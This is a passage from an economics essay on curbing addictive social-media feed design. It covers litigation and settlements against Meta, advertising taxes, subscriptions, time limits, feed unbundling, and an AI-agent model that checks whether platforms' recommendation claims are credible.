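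Those shares are far higher than Twitter's opt-out rate, perhaps because parents and the state promote the mode. But most of the teenagers kept the ordinary feed, so Douyin and Kwai still have a strong incentive to compete for their time there, even though both must follow the same rules.

The 2022 rules that give China's government power over addictive ranking also require companies to promote "mainstream" values. This gives the government power over what people read, which supporters of feed rules elsewhere would not want to copy.

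### American objections to European rules

A government that acts first may face retaliation from the United States, where most of the large platforms are based. In February 2025 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign taxes and regulations that burden American technology companies, and the White House said the EU's Digital Services Act would face scrutiny. Trump repeated the threat that August. In December 2025, weeks after the European Commission fined X €120 million under the act, the United States barred entry to five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had helped create the law.

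American officials argue that European rules single out US companies and censor speech. But the Digital Services Act applies equally to TikTok and large European services, and the fine on X did not concern how it ranks posts. The objection is also weaker against limits on feeds, because California has gone further than the EU for users under 16.

Threats of this kind can work. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, within days of Trump breaking off trade talks over it. Such threats did not stop the European Commission from proposing the Digital Fairness Act in 2026, but the EU has a much larger market to bargain with than Canada or Australia.

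The threat of trade retaliation gives governments a problem similar to the one platforms face. Each government may want limits on feeds but prefer that another country face the retaliation for introducing them. Countries that act together are harder to punish individually, so small countries have a reason to coordinate their laws even if a national rule would cover enough rivals to protect the companies that comply.

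## Changing what engagement earns instead of the feed itself

A government can also leave feeds alone and change how much an addictive design earns. In the earlier game between two platforms, a company that chooses the addictive version gets 0.084 more of each user's attention at a cost of 0.03, a net gain of 0.054. Damages raise that cost, taxes and subscriptions lower the value of the extra attention, and time limits reduce how much of it a company can win. If one of these measures removes the whole gain, a company does better without the addictive design, whatever its rivals do.

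### Damages as a tax on a feature

Suppose each platform expects to pay damages of 0.06 for every period in which it uses the addictive version.

| | Platform 2 restrained | Platform 2 addictive |
|---|---|---|
| **Platform 1 restrained** | 1 gets 0.500, 2 gets 0.500 | 1 gets 0.416, 2 gets 0.494 |
| **Platform 1 addictive** | 1 gets 0.494, 2 gets 0.416 | 1 gets 0.410, 2 gets 0.410 |

Each platform now earns more by holding back, whether its rival is restrained (0.500 against 0.494) or addictive (0.416 against 0.410). Both therefore hold back, so neither pays damages and each earns 0.500, up from 0.470. A tax of 0.06 on the feature would have the same effect, as would any expected payment above 0.054.

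If only the first platform faces damages, it still does better by dropping the addictive version of its feed, but its rival keeps it. The first platform gets 0.416 and the rival 0.554. So damages can change one company's feed without a joint rule, but that company loses users' time to rivals that don't face damages.

A judge in New Mexico gave this kind of loss as a reason for leaving Meta's feeds alone. In August 2026, Bryan Biedscheid ruled in the state's case over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram, likening the harm to pollution from factories. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, limit under-18s in the state to 90 hours a month and display warnings, but he did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendations. According to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), he reasoned that the whole industry uses these features, so restricting them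 only at Meta would harm the company.

### The verdicts so far

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, the first verdict on addictive design in a young person's own lawsuit. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June. Both companies appealed in July.

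Few other cases have reached a jury. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two young people chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims. Jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial began in late October, but Meta, TikTok and YouTube had all settled by the end of that week, leaving only Snap as a defendant. The first school district due for a federal trial also settled with all four companies. The next district, in Tucson, is due for trial in January 2027, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group. Thousands of lawsuits are still pending.

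A New Mexico jury had already imposed $375 million in penalties, and Biedscheid's order brought the total to $942 million. Meta said it would appeal. In October another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, but Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reports that this case concerned misleading users about privacy and content moderation. The ruling shows how large a state's penalties can be, but it does not raise the cost of an addictive feed.

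### How large damages would have to be

Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $64.6 billion, or $6 million about every 12 minutes. The $942 million is a little over a day's revenue. Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, and investors seemed unconcerned by the New Mexico judgments, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

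For damages to change a design, they have to exceed what the company would lose by dropping it. Facebook's move away from viral videos in 2017 reduced time on the site by about 5%. If a similar change today cut Meta's revenue by 5%, it would cost about $13 billion a year. The change would pay for itself only if Meta expected it to prevent more than 2,000 verdicts a year, at $6 million each.

Meta has much less revenue at stake with teenagers, who bring in less than 1% of its total. If a milder feed cut the time they spend on it by a fifth, Meta would lose at most about $0.5 billion a year, equal to roughly 85 such verdicts. Damages could plausibly change what teenagers see without affecting the feed for adults. This estimate leaves out teenagers' value to Meta as future adult users.

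The payment also has to depend on what the company does next. The company owes a fixed bill for past conduct whether it keeps infinite scroll or drops it, so only the prospect of further claims gives it a reason to change. Those claims mostly come from people who say they suffered serious harm. Someone who loses half an hour's sleep to a feed is unlikely to sue, even if millions of others do too. A company may therefore find it cheaper to identify the few users most likely to come to serious harm than to make the feed milder for everyone.

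### A settlement that depends on rivals

In August 2026 Meta settled with nearly every US state over harm to teenagers, admitting no wrongdoing. The settlement still needed a judge's approval when the states announced it. Meta agreed to pay at least $12.2 billion and as much as $17.1 billion, depending on whether companies such as TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept similar terms, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). Expert Institute reports that Meta will pay the guaranteed part over ten years. Each year's payment is about 0.5% of Meta's current revenue.

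The limits on Meta's apps also depend on its rivals. The Alaska Department of Law describes a combined limit of two hours a day for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, with compulsory pauses, for five years. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube adopt comparable terms, the limit becomes 60 minutes on each platform. Meta must also let teenagers choose a chronological feed and hide like counts from them by default. But one critic in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the settlement does not deal with infinite scroll.

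Meta justified its appeal to TikTok and YouTube in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) by saying that when teens face limits on one app, "they simply move to another". The payment experiment suggests this is only partly true, at least for the adults it studied, because only about a third of the time they stopped spending on Instagram went to Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube combined. But Meta agreed to pay about $5 billion more if its rivals had to follow, which is stronger evidence of its fear of losing users to them than a press release is.

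Meta may also hope that the settlement will hurt its rivals more than itself. *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice* (Swift and Dinzeo, 2026) points out that the deal could bring competitors under the same rules while leaving Meta's recommendation business largely intact. This may explain why Meta supports a joint limit on teenagers' time while suing to block California's limit on personalised feeds, which would also apply to its rivals.

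Meta is paying the states, which can sue its competitors, whereas paying a competitor directly to hold back would risk an antitrust case. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls the extra payment a "bounty" and has found no precedent for it. The payment gives states a financial reason to press for Meta's terms even if other terms would help users more. AEI, a think tank, lists "regulatory capture via litigation" among the criticisms of the deal.

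TikTok's settlement with Alabama a month later has a different condition. The state gets $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with TikTok. That gives Alabama a reason to want other states to settle, but it puts no pressure on TikTok's competitors.

### Taxing advertising revenue

Some economists would tax the revenue that platforms earn from attention. Paul Romer proposed a tax on targeted digital advertising in 2019, with higher rates for larger companies, partly to push them towards subscriptions. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson proposed a flat 50% tax on digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year.

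Such a tax treats rivals alike, but it is a weak deterrent because it falls on all advertising revenue, however the company won the attention. In the two-platform game, a 50% tax halves the value of the extra attention from 0.084 to 0.042, still more than the addictive version's cost of 0.03. The companies would give up that version only if the rate exceeded 64%. If an addictive feature cost nothing to run, as infinite scroll almost does, no rate below 100% would be enough.

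The tax reduces addictiveness more when each further increase in addictiveness costs more than the last. If the cost in the example is 2.5d², a 50% tax would halve addictiveness from 0.1 to 0.05. Rising costs of this kind might describe spending on ever larger ranking models better than infinite scroll.

Romer's tax could also lead companies to switch from advertising to subscriptions. Suppose a company earns $100 a year from a user through ads and could earn $70 through a subscription. A tax of more than 30% on advertising alone would make the subscription more profitable. At lower rates, the company might show more ads or charge advertisers more instead. Maryland passed the first American tax on digital advertising in 2021, but its rates of 2.5% to 10% are probably too low to change companies' choices. A national tax outside the United States could also provoke the kind of trade threat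 that made Canada drop its digital services tax.

### Paying with money instead of time

Ichihashi and Kim also solve their model for platforms that charge a fixed price and show no ads. These platforms earn nothing from an extra minute of use, so they all choose zero addictiveness, which lets them charge more for joining. Competition then always helps the user, because a monopolist would charge the full value of its service.

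However, the user can be worse off paying for platforms that aren't addictive than using free, addictive ones. In the example with one unit of attention to divide, two platforms with zero addictiveness are worth 0.787 to the user together, and one alone is worth 0.632. Each platform can therefore charge 0.155, the amount the user would lose by dropping it. After paying both, the user is left with 0.477, compared with 0.565 from the two free, addictive platforms.

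The free platforms leave the user better off than subscription platforms would because addictiveness strengthens the user's threat to leave. A user who drops one addictive platform gets a lot from spending the saved time on the other, so each platform has to offer more to keep them. Ichihashi and Kim prove this for any number of competing platforms, provided that the user's total attention is fixed and using it is no burden. The result assumes that users foresee how a feed will affect them. Naive users may not threaten to leave in this way, so they might gain more from subscriptions than the model suggests.

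In practice, a subscription also leaves some reward for extra minutes. Netflix charges a flat fee but still plays the next episode automatically, perhaps because people who watch more are less likely to cancel. YouTube Premium removes ads, but YouTube also offers a free service that earns more when people watch for longer. A large platform that relied entirely on subscriptions would also exclude people who could not afford it.

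### Limits on time

A limit on how long people can use platforms reduces what platforms gain from being addictive, but its effect depends on whether it covers people's total time or their time on each platform. The table shows the solution to Ichihashi and Kim's example with two free platforms, in which each unit of attention lowers the user's payoff by 0.5.

| Limit on the user's time | Addictiveness of each platform | Total time | User's payoff |
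|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1 in total | 0.163 | 1.00 | 0.072 |
| 0.54 in total | 0.057 | 0.54 | 0.113 |
| 0.25 in total | 0.014 | 0.25 | 0.085 |
| 0.693 on each platform | 0 | 1.39 | 0.307 |

A limit on total time makes the platforms less addictive because they can no longer make the user spend longer overall. But each can still take some of the permitted time from the other, so addictiveness never falls to zero. The best total limit for the user is about 0.54, because below that they lose more from having too little time than they gain from less addictive platforms.

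If users' time on each platform is limited, a company cannot gain more time from users who have reached its limit, or lose time to a rival whose users have reached theirs. In the table, 0.693 is how long the user would choose to spend on each platform if neither were addictive, so the limit takes away no time the user wants. This assumes that a platform with nothing to gain from addictiveness will not use it.

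Regulators would find it hard to set the right limit because people want different amounts of time on each app. If the limit in the example were 0.8, each platform would raise its addictiveness to 0.107 to fill the extra time, and the user's payoff would fall to 0.2. Many real limits are looser still. New Mexico's 90 hours a month is three hours a day, while average Instagram use is about 46 minutes a day, according to Meta's documents. A company can still compete for more time from anyone below the limit. China's limit of 40 minutes a day for under-14s on Douyin is more likely to affect ordinary users.

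Ichihashi and Kim show that letting people set their own limits would not change the platforms. One user among millions has no influence on a company's design, so each would choose the loosest limit and hope that others restrained themselves.

### Letting users choose who ranks their feed

Another proposal, which its supporters call unbundling, is to separate the ranking from the platform. Instagram would host the posts and conversations, while the user picked another company or a charity to rank them. The ranking service would then gain by being chosen instead of by keeping people on Instagram.

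In Ichihashi and Kim's model, platforms give up addictiveness when they compete for members instead of users' time. Unbundling could create that kind of competition within an app if each user settled on one ranking service. But people who switched between several feeds would bring back the competition for their time, and naive users might choose the most absorbing one. A ranking service funded by ads would also have the same incentives as the platform it replaced.

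Bluesky's custom feeds show that the idea can work technically. But some of them rank by engagement, and it is unclear how many users rely on them instead of Bluesky's own feeds. On a much larger platform, most people might keep the default, as nearly all Twitter users did.

Interoperability lets people on one service see and answer posts on another, which makes leaving easier. A student could then leave Instagram and still hear about parties. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.1 for losing touch with friends raised addictiveness from 0.168 to 0.264. Interoperability that removed this penalty would bring addictiveness back to 0.168, but no lower, because the platforms would still compete for time. Data portability, the right to take one's contacts and history to another service, helps people move but does not keep them in touch with friends who stay behind.

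The European Union's Digital Markets Act of 2022 required the largest messaging services to connect with smaller ones, but did not require this of social networks. A 2025 Utah law requires social media companies to support portability and interoperability. Sharing posts with outside services creates a privacy risk, because a user who takes a conversation elsewhere also takes what friends wrote in it. In the model by Banchio and colleagues, a rule that only partly reduces a dominant platform's advantage can make its feed worse.

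### AI agents that choose among platforms

Software could also make the choice each time the user wants something. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models an AI agent that asks several platforms for a recommendation and picks one on the user's behalf. In this model, the platforms cannot change their items, but they can exaggerate how well an item suits the user, which resembles clickbait more than addictive design.

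Each item has a true value between 0 and 1, and the platform chooses how much of the gap between that value and 1 to cover by exaggerating:

claimed value = true value + exaggeration × (1 − true value)

Suppose the user's current platform offers an item worth 0.7, and two others offer items worth 0.9 and 0.2. If all three exaggerate as much as possible, each claims a value of 1, so the agent can't tell the items apart and picks at random. The user then gets 0.6 on average, less than the 0.7 from staying with the current platform. A platform that made a more modest claim would only reduce its own chance of being picked. Maximum exaggeration by every platform is therefore a Nash equilibrium, as Zheng and colleagues prove, though they do not show that real platforms would end up there.

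Their remedy is a credibility check. After the user tries an item, the agent compares the item's true value with the platform's claim and subtracts the difference from that platform's future claims. At the fastest setting, the agent in the example needs only one trial of each platform. It then subtracts 0.3, 0.1 and 0.8 from the three claims of 1 to get the true values of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2. The platforms can still exaggerate, but their claims no longer mislead the agent.

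The check works only if each platform exaggerates by a fairly steady amount. A platform could make honest claims until the agent trusted it and then start to exaggerate. To guarantee that the user benefits, Zheng and colleagues assume a limit on such swings, but they note that self-interested platforms might not stay within it.

The agent also has to learn about every platform from one user's experience, so the number of trials it needs grows in proportion to the number of platforms. Suppose there are 20 platforms. The user's current one offers a value of 0.7, another offers 1 and the other 18 offer nothing. The user would get an average of at most 0.17 over the first ten requests, because the agent keeps trying new platforms while the untried ones all still claim to be perfect. In simulated markets, the check eventually made users better off than they were on their original platform. In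 a test based on Amazon data, it corrected some of the exaggeration, but users still did worse on average than if they had stayed on their original platform.

The model assumes the agent learns the exact value of whatever the user has tried. A real agent would have to estimate it, and the easiest evidence to collect would be how long the user watched. But relying on watch time would reward platforms for holding attention, much as their own ranking systems do now. Asking users whether an item had been worth their time would give the agent a better measure but less data. Platforms funded by advertising would also have a reason to block an agent that fetched one video and left before the next one played.
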